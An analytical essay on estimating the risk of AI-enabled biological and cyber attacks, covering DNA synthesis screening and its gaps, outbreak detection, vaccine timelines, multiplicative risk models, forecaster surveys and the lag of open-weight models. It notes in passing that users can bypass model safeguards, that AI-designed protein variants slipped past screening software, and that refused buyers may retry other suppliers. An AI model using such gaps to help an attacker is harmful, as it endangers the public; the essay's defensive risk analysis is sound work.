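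The balance for power and water depends more on how far AI can replace the months of preparation. Withers thinks the most destabilizing development could be full automation of an attack, from choosing the target to causing the damage, because states could then cause disruption when they wanted instead of planning it long in advance. Models that can work for days without supervision make this more plausible than it was in 2025. But studying a particular plant may require documents or equipment that aren't online, and engineers can still close switches by hand.

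The number of observed attacks is a poor guide to this kind of risk. US intelligence agencies believe Chinese state hackers have already gained access to American critical infrastructure so that they could disrupt it in a major crisis. A count of attacks would not include that access until the hackers used it. For a state that already has such access, better AI may matter less than whether the state still expects the victim to identify it and retaliate.

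## For biological attacks, compare causing an outbreak with stopping one

A contagious disease can keep spreading after the attacker stops acting. A bomb harms only the people near it, and a hacker who has broken into one hospital still has to break into the next. Defenders have to notice the outbreak, identify its cause, develop a countermeasure, make enough of it and get it to whole populations. Many researchers therefore think biology favors the attacker.

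Amodei is more worried about biology than about any other kind of attack, because it could do so much damage and is so difficult to defend against. He says biological agents spread quickly on their own, while defenders have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Much of the damage is done before defenders can act, unless they respond extremely fast, which they rarely do. He therefore wants to rely mainly on preventing attacks, at least until technology improves the defense. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where he thinks defenders could keep up if they invest enough.

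An invented example shows how much time matters. Suppose an outbreak starts with ten people and the total number infected doubles every five days.

| Day on which someone notices | People infected by then |
|---|---|
| 30 | 640 |
| 60 | 41,000 |
| 90 | 2.6 million |

A real outbreak would probably slow down before day 90 as people changed their behavior. But defenders who notice it on day 30 instead of day 60 face an outbreak one sixty-fourth the size.

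The argument is much weaker for biological agents that don't pass between people, because they harm only those directly exposed. Even contagious diseases often die out before spreading widely. In a 2021 study of how COVID-19 began, Pekar and colleagues estimated that when a similar virus enters the human population, it would die out on its own more than two-thirds of the time.

Bengio and colleagues are more cautious than Amodei. They describe the balance between offensive and defensive uses of AI as uncertain, and the evidence on how the two interact as limited. But they give reasons to doubt that safeguards on AI will be enough. They cite a 2025 study of specialized biological AI tools by Webster and colleagues, which found that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of these were fully open source. Another survey they cite found that only 3% of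 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. If so many tools are freely available, more depends on defenses outside AI.

### Screening DNA orders

Biologists routinely order custom-made DNA from companies. Screening an order means checking whether it matches a sequence of concern, such as part of a dangerous pathogen, and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes the step where a digital sequence becomes physical material as the key point for stopping misuse. AI can help someone design or understand a sequence, but it can't supply the physical DNA.

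Screening began as a voluntary practice. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made a virus by chemical synthesis. Companies were using screening software by the mid-2000s, and the US government issued its first guidance in 2010.

In the best-known test of the system, Edison, Toner and Esvelt of MIT reported that 36 of 38 providers filled an order that should have raised concern (*Evaluating the robustness of current nucleic acid synthesis screening*, 2024). This is strong evidence that voluntary screening was unreliable at the time. It doesn't mean that 36 providers would have enabled an attack, because turning DNA into a weapon takes much more work.

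AI design tools also create a newer problem for screening software, which traditionally looks for similarity to known sequences. In a Microsoft-led study published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues found that these tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that some screening software missed. They worked entirely on computers, so they did not establish whether the altered proteins would function. Before publishing, they told the software's developers, most of whom updated their products. The updated software caught about 97% of the altered versions judged most likely to work.

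The repair resembled a successful software patch. Researchers found the weakness before any known attacker used it, and a few developers could fix it for many DNA companies at once. But the remaining 3% may be the hardest to catch, and design tools have improved since then. AI can also help screeners predict what an unfamiliar sequence does, but it is much less useful for persuading companies to start screening.

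In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio sets targets for 2030. It wants more than 80% of DNA providers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. It also wants legitimate customers to be able to buy DNA cheaply and easily.

Suppose 80% of providers screen orders and 90% of those catch a particular order. An order sent to a random provider then has a 28% chance of being filled. If a refused buyer can try two more providers, the chance that at least one of the three fills the order rises to about 63%. If the first refusal leads to a report and a visit from the police, the chance stays close to 28%. Reporting suspicious orders can therefore matter as much as detecting them.

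### Screening rules in late 2026

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a new DNA screening policy, 15 months after the deadline in the president's order. According to the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders with verified software, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. NIST will test the screening, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

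The policy's main gap is that it doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A lone attacker is also unlikely to have federal funding, so the policy works against such a person mainly if suppliers decide to screen all their customers. Many may do so, but NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

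Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close this gap. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the bills into one law for all suppliers early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Major American DNA companies support a law for the whole market, partly because companies that screen now compete with others that avoid the cost. In June 2026, researchers, national security experts and former White House officials also used GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) to call for mandatory screening.

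The European Union had no common screening requirement in force by late 2026. The European Commission proposed one in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. It would cover every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with penalties of up to 5% of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. The act also deals with medicines, and Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026) reported in June that ministers disagreed about longer drug monopolies. They agreed on an accompanying directive, according to Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026), but the dispute over drug monopolies could delay the screening requirement.

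The United Kingdom published detailed guidance in October 2024, but it is voluntary. In August 2026, Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* reported that the government planned tighter controls on the use of AI in technology for making genes.

*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* notes that no binding global standard exists for screening orders of synthetic nucleic acids, so the checks on an order can depend more on where the customer places it than on how dangerous it is. An international technical standard has existed since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* points out that countries don't have to adopt it. China and India have no national screening policy, although major Chinese companies have joined an industry group whose members promise to screen orders.

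American law could still have a wide effect because US buyers account for roughly 30% to 40% of purchases worldwide, and foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep them as customers. Mehta and Hopkins think US requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders.

### Early detection

If prevention fails, the response can't start until someone notices the outbreak. China reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases on December 31, 2019. Pekar and colleagues estimated that the first person had caught COVID-19 between mid-October and mid-November, so the disease had already been spreading for roughly six to eleven weeks.

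Most medical tests find only what a doctor asks the laboratory to look for. Reading all the genetic material in a sample, for example from sewage, can reveal a pathogen that nobody suspected. AI can search the enormous amount of data this produces for unfamiliar sequences and track which ones are becoming more common. But people still have to collect the samples, run the sequencing machines and pay for both, even in years without an outbreak.

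False alarms are a problem here too. If 1,000 sites each run one test a week and 0.1% of tests give a false alarm, the network produces about one false alarm a week. Laboratories could easily check that many, but a government that closed schools after every alarm would soon start ignoring the alarms.

Governments also have to act on a real warning. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on January 10, 2020, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on January 30. Many countries took no strong measures until March. Better detection would have started this process earlier, but governments would still have hesitated for weeks.

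*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats COVID-19 as a stress test that exposed failures in American monitoring. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) goes further and argues that the US system is structurally incapable of detecting and responding to some kinds of threat. Britain adopted a new approach to monitoring in July 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026).

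### Protective equipment and clean air

Masks, ventilation, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light can reduce the spread of many airborne diseases before scientists have identified the cause, or even before anyone has noticed an outbreak.

These measures are especially valuable together. Suppose each infected person would normally infect 2.5 others, and masks and clean air each prevent 40% of infections. The table shows an outbreak that starts with 100 infected people over ten rounds of infection.

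| Measures | People each case infects | New infections in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 950,000 |
| Masks or clean air | 1.5 | 5,800 |
| Both | 0.9 | 35 |

Either measure alone slows the outbreak, but the two together end it, because each case then infects fewer than one other person on average. The 40% figures are invented, and real ones would vary with the disease and with how many people wear masks properly.

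Strong laboratory results for ultraviolet light do not guarantee fewer infections in practice. In 2022 Eadie and colleagues reported that lamps using far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that appears safer for skin and eyes, reduced airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by about 98%. But in a randomized trial in four Australian care homes, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025, ultraviolet air treatment did not significantly reduce respiratory infections on the main measure. Residents may have caught infections in rooms without the lamps, or from people too close to them for the lamps to help.

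AI can do relatively little to speed up physical defenses such as masks, filters and lamps. It could help engineers design filters or decide where to put lamps, but good masks already exist, and supplying and installing equipment takes longer than designing it. In March 2020, US officials said the national stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks that health workers might need during a year of severe pandemic. A country that buys masks in advance doesn't have to compete for them during an outbreak, regardless of how capable its AI is.

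### Vaccines and treatments

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine is a useful test of how much AI could shorten the response, because the company designed it so quickly.

| Stage | Date | Days since the genome was published |
|---|---|---|
| Design finished | January 13, 2020 | 3 |
| First volunteer vaccinated | March 16 | 66 |
| Large trial began | July 27 | 199 |
| First results of the large trial | November 16 | 311 |
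| US emergency authorization | December 18 | 343 |

If AI had designed the vaccine instantly, it would have saved at most three of the 343 days. The large trial took 112 days to produce a result because researchers had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease. AI might help researchers find volunteers, analyze results and prepare documents, but it can't make side effects appear sooner.

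The example understates what AI could do for an unfamiliar disease. Moderna could work so fast because scientists had studied related viruses for years. For some diseases, scientists have failed to design a good vaccine after decades of trying. AI could shorten that earlier research considerably. It would then be most useful before an outbreak, when scientists still have time to test what it proposes.

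Most people still had to wait for a vaccine after it was authorized. At the end of 2021, almost two years after scientists published the virus's genome, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Factories needed specialized equipment and ingredients, and rich countries had bought much of the early supply. Some vaccines also had to stay extremely cold during transport, and some people who could get a dose didn't want it.

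The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder of vaccines, wants a vaccine ready for authorization and large-scale production within 100 days of scientists identifying a new pandemic threat. In a 2024 modeling study, Barnsley and colleagues estimated that meeting this goal for COVID-19 would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths. Meeting the 100-day goal depends heavily on work done in advance, such as testing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses and keeping factories and trial networks ready.

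Treatments can arrive sooner. Eli Lilly gave its first COVID-19 antibody to a volunteer on June 1, 2020, and received US emergency authorization on November 9. Five months later, regulators withdrew authorization for using it alone because new variants resisted it. Faster design could help defenders keep up with new variants, although each new antibody would still have to be tested and manufactured.

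OpenAI's recent work on proteins shows how quickly the design stage is improving. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reported that general-purpose models could design new proteins using reasoning and code, with some help from specialized models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to all five chosen targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*.

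This helps defenders because many treatments and diagnostic tests depend on a protein that attaches to a particular target. At that success rate, a laboratory that tests 100 designs can expect about 11 to bind. It must then find out whether any of them neutralizes the pathogen, lasts long enough in the body and is safe. An attacker might also benefit from better protein design, but a defender with a legitimate laboratory can test the results openly and at scale.

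Governments are starting to fund this kind of work. In October 2026, Britain announced a program to use AI against biological threats, with up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Bengio and colleagues think AI for detection, vaccines and drugs will likely be a key part of the response, given the limits of current safeguards.

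### Vaccines and software patches

A software company can copy a finished patch to every customer within minutes at almost no cost, but a vaccine maker has to produce every dose separately, and someone then has to inject it. Two doses for each of the world's 8 billion people would be 16 billion doses. Even after an enormous effort, manufacturers made only about 11 billion COVID-19 vaccine doses in 2021.

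Installing patches can also be slow, as the PHP emergency showed, but the owner of an unpatched server can disconnect it and restore lost data from a backup. People can isolate themselves only for a limited time, and deaths are permanent. A faulty patch is easier to reverse than a harmful vaccine, so regulators have good reason to require trials that software makers don't need.

AI therefore helps defenders less in biology than its performance on design tasks suggests. If design takes 1% of the time needed to protect people, making it ten times faster saves less than 1%. For software, design and testing can take a much larger share of that time.

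Biological defenders have an advantage over cyber defenders because their attackers learn more slowly. A hacker can try thousands of targets in a day and learn from each failure, whereas a biological attacker has to run physical experiments, which take time, materials and skill even when they fail. Biology may favor an attacker who already has a working weapon, but developing one may be very hard.

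### How large is the attacker's advantage?

Practical skill is the most immediate obstacle to causing an outbreak. In the laboratory trial described earlier, AI did not clearly help novices finish the core tasks. This is a good reason to doubt that a novice could release a pathogen after a few chatbot conversations. The result is much less reassuring about trained scientists, or about a future in which machines do more of the laboratory work.

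An attacker also needs materials, and screening orders for them could make this obstacle more reliable. Amodei supports mandatory screening as a complement to safeguards on AI models, not a substitute. That seems right, because the two fail in different ways. A user who gets past a model's safeguards still needs materials, and a supplier may catch an order from someone who runs an open-weight model privately, with nobody monitoring it. Screening helps less against an attacker who already works in a laboratory.

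A contagious disease could infect the attackers and their own supporters. That risk probably deters some attackers, especially a state or a movement that wants to govern, but it matters far less to someone who expects to die and doesn't care who else dies.

Defenses that work against many pathogens are the best answer to Amodei's argument about timing. He is right that a vaccine developed after an attack will probably come too late for many people. Air-cleaning systems already in place don't have to wait for detection, design or trials, and an attacker can't easily avoid them by choosing an unfamiliar disease. They would also reduce ordinary infections, so the money would not be wasted if no attack came.

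The difficulty is getting anyone to install it. The United States has about 6 million commercial buildings, so improving the air in each at an average of $20,000 (an invented figure) would cost $120 billion. That is less than 1% of the $16 trillion that the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 as the cost of COVID-19 to the country. But building owners would pay most of the cost while the public received most of the benefit, and AI does little to change that.

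## Combine the estimates into a risk

Multiplying the estimates from the earlier steps gives the number of successful attacks to expect in a year:

`Expected attacks per year = people with the motive × share who try × chance of going unnoticed × chance of success`

Each factor applies only to the people left after the previous one, so the chance of success is the chance that a plot causes severe harm if nobody stops it. Studies of past plots provide a starting point for the third factor, and trials of AI help to adjust the fourth. It is easy to count the same obstacle twice. For example, the share of past lone plots that succeeded already reflects both detection and failure, so it replaces both of the last two factors.

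Suppose 1,000 people in a country want to cause mass death. Each year 1% of them try, 20% of those go unnoticed, and 1% of the unnoticed plots succeed. These invented figures give 1,000 × 1% × 20% × 1% = 0.02 successful attacks a year, or one every 50 years on average. If AI doubled the share who try, raised the chance of going unnoticed to 30% and tripled the chance of success, there would be 0.18 successful attacks a year, nine times as many.

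If attacks happen independently at a steady rate of λ per year, the chance of at least one in T years is

`P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−λT)`

| Case | Expected attacks per year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.02 | 18% |
| With AI | 0.18 | 83% |
| With AI and a defense that halves success | 0.09 | 59% |

None of the three changes was very large, but together they multiply the rate by 2 × 1.5 × 3 = 9. Someone who studied only the chance of success would have reported a threefold increase. The effects of defenses also multiply, so three defenses that each halve a different factor would bring the rate back to about 0.02.

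As with the steps of a single attack, one factor close to zero keeps the result close to zero. Suppose attackers need a material they can hardly ever buy, which keeps their chance of success at 0.01%. Even with twice as many attempts and a 30% chance of going unnoticed, we would expect only one successful attack in about 1,700 years. The smallest factor deserves the most careful checking, because if the chance of success is really 0.1%, the risk is ten times higher.

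### Factors that affect one another

Multiplying averages works only if the factors are unrelated, and they probably aren't. Patient, organized people are likely to be better at both staying hidden and doing the technical work. Suppose ten people try each year. One has a 65% chance of going unnoticed and a 10% chance of success, while the other nine have a 15% chance of going unnoticed and no chance of success. The averages are still 20% and 1%, but the expected number of attacks is 0.065, more than three times the original 0.02.

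Attackers also change their plans. If a new control completely blocks one kind of attack, but half of the people it stops switch to another kind that works half as often, the control prevents three-quarters of the successful attacks. It may prevent a larger share of the deaths if the second kind is less deadly. A higher chance of success may persuade more people to try, so an analyst who raises one factor should reconsider the others.

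The rate may also change after the first attack, because governments would probably spend much more on defense and other people might copy the attacker. This wouldn't affect the 83% figure, which concerns only the first attack, but the expected total of 1.8 attacks in ten years could be too high or too low.

### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

Nobody can measure most of these factors directly, so researchers ask people to estimate either the factors or the overall risk. For the Forecasting Research Institute study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked for the overall risk. They had 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people.

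| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None about AI in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The second and third estimates look inconsistent. A world in which half of non-experts can make a virus seems much more dangerous than one in which AI does well on a test, yet the median estimate for the first world is slightly lower. The figures are probably best read as "about 1%" rather than compared precisely.

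In the experts' estimates, safeguards and screening remove almost nine-tenths of the added risk. But the experts assumed that developers had to keep frontier models' weights private, that developers protected the models against attempts to bypass safeguards, and that major economies required DNA companies to screen orders and customers. Governments had not met these conditions by late 2026, so the 0.4% figure doesn't describe the risk under current policy.

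Most of the experts thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Later forecasts, however, don't support a current risk of 1.5% a year. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 77 people in connection with the 2025 laboratory trial, after o3 had passed the virology test. Their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. These respondents were a different group, and their question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, the result suggests that forecasters now treat the virology test as a weaker sign of danger than the first group expected to.

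The same survey checked forecasters against a real result. They had to predict what share of novices would complete the core laboratory tasks.

| Group | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 40% | 30% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 16% | 8% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest to predicting the trial's result. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who took a second survey lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

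Individual estimates varied widely around these medians. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times higher.

"Human-caused" in this survey also includes laboratory accidents, so a rise in the total can understate the rise in deliberate harm. If accidents made up 0.2 points of the 0.3% (the 0.2 is an invented figure) and AI didn't affect them, a rise in the total to 0.7% would mean that the risk of a deliberate epidemic had increased fivefold, from 0.1% to 0.5%, while the total had slightly more than doubled.

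### Models of AI cyber risk

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model separately estimates the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage in dollars, then multiplies them. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divided each attack into steps and assumed that the attacker must complete all of them.

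The researchers first estimated every factor without AI, using incident data and expert review. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had full access to an AI model that could solve cybersecurity test problems of a given difficulty. For one kind of attack, ransomware against small companies, nine experts gave estimates and revised them after a discussion. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000, so for the other eight kinds of attack the researchers had an AI model play various experts. A computer then repeatedly drew a random value from the range given for each factor and multiplied the values together. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a range for the total risk.

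AI models from late 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine cases. No single factor explained most of the increase across all of them, so AI seemed to affect both how many attacks happen and how well they work.

The estimated risk fell for espionage by top states and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But their ranges were also narrower than those in the estimates without AI, and left out some of the very high values that had raised the average. Part of the apparent fall therefore came from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. For ransomware against small companies, where the researchers could compare the two groups, human experts estimated increases that were sometimes more than ten times as large as those from the simulated experts.

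Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an essay on the project by the research organization SaferAI, acknowledges that the models treat the factors as independent and assume that defenses stay the same, and that the models have not been checked against real incidents. The essay defends the attempt by comparing it with the first major risk calculation for nuclear reactors. That study drew intense criticism after it was published in 1975, but it had found that seemingly minor failures contributed most to the risk, and the Three Mile Island accident four years later began with such failures.

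One reader of the essay argued that experts would do better if researchers asked them directly for the total risk. Attackers try harder when they stand to gain more, and defenders spend more when losses grow. An expert can account for these responses, but a fixed formula can't. SaferAI replied that narrow questions are easier to answer and reveal where people disagree. It seems best to use both methods and investigate any large difference between their results.

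Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, combined such estimates for worms, programs that spread between computers by themselves. They considered a case in which an open-weight model without safeguards enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop the powerful exploits that a major worm needs. By multiplying attackers' ability, their willingness and the likely damage, they estimated that this would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage. They also asked small groups of experts and superforecasters to estimate the totals.

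| Median estimate for 2026 | No further AI progress | With this AI ability |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: chance of a worm that does at least $10 billion in damage | 12% | 41% |
| Superforecasters: the same | 5% | 15% |
| Experts: expected damage from all worms | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Superforecasters: the same | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Destructive worms have caused an average of about $1 billion in damage a year since 2009, so even the survey estimates that assume no further AI progress are at least ten times the historical figure. Halstead and Righetti found the survey estimates implausible and gave more weight to their other methods. The relative increase, between two and five times, may be more reliable than the dollar amounts, but it is still rough because each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 people.

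Forecasts of when AI would reach this ability already look too late. The median expert expected it in the early 2030s and the median superforecaster around 2030. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos wrote 181 working exploits in a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with two in several hundred attempts by an earlier Claude model. Halstead and Righetti don't think AI has met their condition, because nobody has publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards, but they can't rule out that such a version would meet it.

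AI's cyber abilities have also grown faster than the UK AI Security Institute expected. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that these abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and two new models then did substantially better than the new trend predicted.

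Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how soon AI would do well on tests, but in the laboratory trial they overestimated how much AI would help people do the work. An analyst who corrects only the first mistake will probably overestimate the risk.

### Rare extreme attacks

Expected harm is an average, so a few extreme possibilities can account for most of it. In the worm survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that worms would do between $100 million and $1 billion in damage in 2026 without further AI progress, and a 0.095% chance that they would do between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If we take $320 million and $3.2 trillion as typical values for these ranges, the lower range adds about $60 million to the expected damage. The higher range adds about $3 billion, almost 50 times as much, even though it is about 200 times less likely.

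This makes the average very sensitive to the estimated probability. Few people can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, but the difference changes the average by almost $3 billion a year.

We can't determine the risk from past damage alone. Most of the historical average comes from two worms of 2017, NotPetya and WannaCry. WannaCry did about a tenth as much damage as NotPetya, and it contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions of these worms could have done around $100 billion in damage. One such attack since 2009 would have made the historical average about ten times higher.

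The same problem affects biology. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a simple model in which AI raises the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. That is an average that no actual year would match, because the figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per attack and none in 99 years out of 100.

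The chances of exceeding several thresholds, such as 50, 10,000 and 1 million deaths, are more informative than an average alone. If a precaution is worthwhile only because of the most extreme case, decision-makers should know that. They may still want it, just as people insure their houses against fire even though most will never have one.

### Broader forecasts of catastrophe

Widely quoted figures about AI catastrophe often measure something different. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gives 12% for AI-enabled weapons and mass harm. Over five years, that is about 2.5% a year, roughly eight times the 0.3% that forecasters gave for a human-caused epidemic.

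The definitions explain part of the gap. The panel counted anything that caused more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in damage, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. But the panel's estimates are also hard to accept together. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be 85%. The risks overlap, which lowers the total, but people who judge risks one at a time can easily give estimates that imply a total they wouldn't believe.

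The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that used a lower threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would drive such an event by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that, if one happened, it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031. Only part of that 16% concerns deliberate severe harm, because the forecasters thought cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure were the most likely causes and put deliberate use of AI as a weapon in a less likely group.

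AI models now also make such forecasts. In July 2026, one matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasting test, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). In September, four frontier models gave a median chance of 6% that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Their answers ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, compared with 2% from human experts. A good record on questions with known answers is encouraging, but it doesn't show how accurate the models are about events that have never happened.

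### How to state the result

A single number such as 0.18 attacks a year looks more certain than it is. In the invented example, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that each factor lies within its range below. The number of people with the motive stays at 1,000.

| Factor | Best guess | Range | Attacks per year if only this factor varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who try | 2% | 1% to 4% | 0.09 to 0.36 |
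| Chance of going unnoticed | 30% | 20% to 45% | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Chance of success | 3% | 0.6% to 15% | 0.04 to 0.9 |

Multiplying all the low values gives 0.012 and multiplying all the high values gives 2.7, but the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and lognormal, so that each estimate is as likely to be too high by a given ratio as too low by that ratio, the 90% range for the total is about 0.03 to 1.1. The average is about 0.33, almost twice the best guess, because the high values raise it more than the low values reduce it.

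Most of the uncertainty here is about whether an unnoticed plotter would succeed. Knowing the exact chance of going unnoticed would barely narrow the range. The analyst could therefore report a best guess of about one attack every five or six years, with a plausible range from one in about 30 years to one a year, and explain the main source of uncertainty.

It also helps to say in advance what would change the estimate. A new laboratory trial in which current models helped far more novices finish the core tasks would be a good reason to raise it. Another trial with no clear effect would be a reason to lower it, if it was large enough to detect one.

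Waiting to see whether attacks happen is a much slower test. The chance of five years without an attack is 90% if the true rate is 0.02 attacks a year and 41% if it is 0.18, so five quiet years would favor the lower rate by only about two to one. The number of detected plots may reveal a change sooner, since in the example it rises from 8 to 14 a year. But that number would also rise if police got better at finding plots, so the analyst has to check whether police methods changed.

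## Identify the conditions that favor attackers and the measures that change them

A risk estimate holds only as long as the conditions behind it do, and the release of one new model can change those conditions. An analyst can use four questions to test the most important conditions in a particular case.

| Question | Test | Attackers have the advantage if |
|---|---|---|
| Can people with bad intent reach the capable model? | Check what an unknown customer can get from it, and whether anyone can download it | Anyone can download it and remove its safeguards |
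| Does another hard step remain? | List the steps that AI doesn't make easier | Nothing left requires rare skill, controlled materials or another person's help |
| Can defenders close weaknesses for good? | Ask whether the same attack would still work a month after defenders learned of it | Defenders can only watch for the next attempt |
| How long is the adoption lag? | Estimate how many defenders will be protected when attackers get the ability | Most defenders will still be waiting |

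*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) lists six factors that influence whether an AI system mostly threatens or protects society: what the system can do, who can use it, how easily people can alter it, how it spreads, what safeguards it has, and the society around it. A model may do well on one factor and badly on another. For example, a company might check its customers carefully but let them retrain the model for new purposes. Corsi and colleagues also point out that restricting access can leave some defenders without the tools they need.

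### How far behind open-weight models are

Restricting access to a dangerous ability usually keeps it from attackers only until someone releases an open-weight model that has it. The time lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is therefore a rough measure of how long such restrictions can last.

The latest estimate is that the best open-weight model is about three months behind closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

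This kind of estimate grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on November 4. An average is steadier, and Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar figure of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks each kind of model can complete.

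Open-weight models seem to be further behind in cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks, with earlier closed models. Analysts should use an estimate for the specific ability they are assessing where one exists, since a model can catch up in mathematics without catching up in hacking or biology.

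The lag can also be misleading because it compares only public models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so defenders who get early access to them may have more time than the estimate suggests. But people can improve an open-weight model after its release, so its first scores may understate what attackers will eventually be able to do with it.

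Wide access has large benefits too. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who use a small open model to diagnose crop disease without an internet connection. A hospital could use an open-weight model to check its own software without sending the code to another company. Mozilla also reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Because the best open-weight model at the time was Chinese, a ban on American ones would have done little to limit what attackers could download.

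### Another hard step

If one step of an attack stays very hard, the whole attack stays unlikely, however much AI helps with the other steps. The most dependable hard steps require the cooperation of someone who can refuse, such as a DNA company that screens its orders. A step that is hard only because it takes skill may become easy with the next model. For example, turning a published software fix into a working attack used to take an expert, but *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that an open-weight model could do this for the Firefox browser before users had received the fix. An analyst who relies on a hard step should therefore say what makes it hard and what would make it easier.

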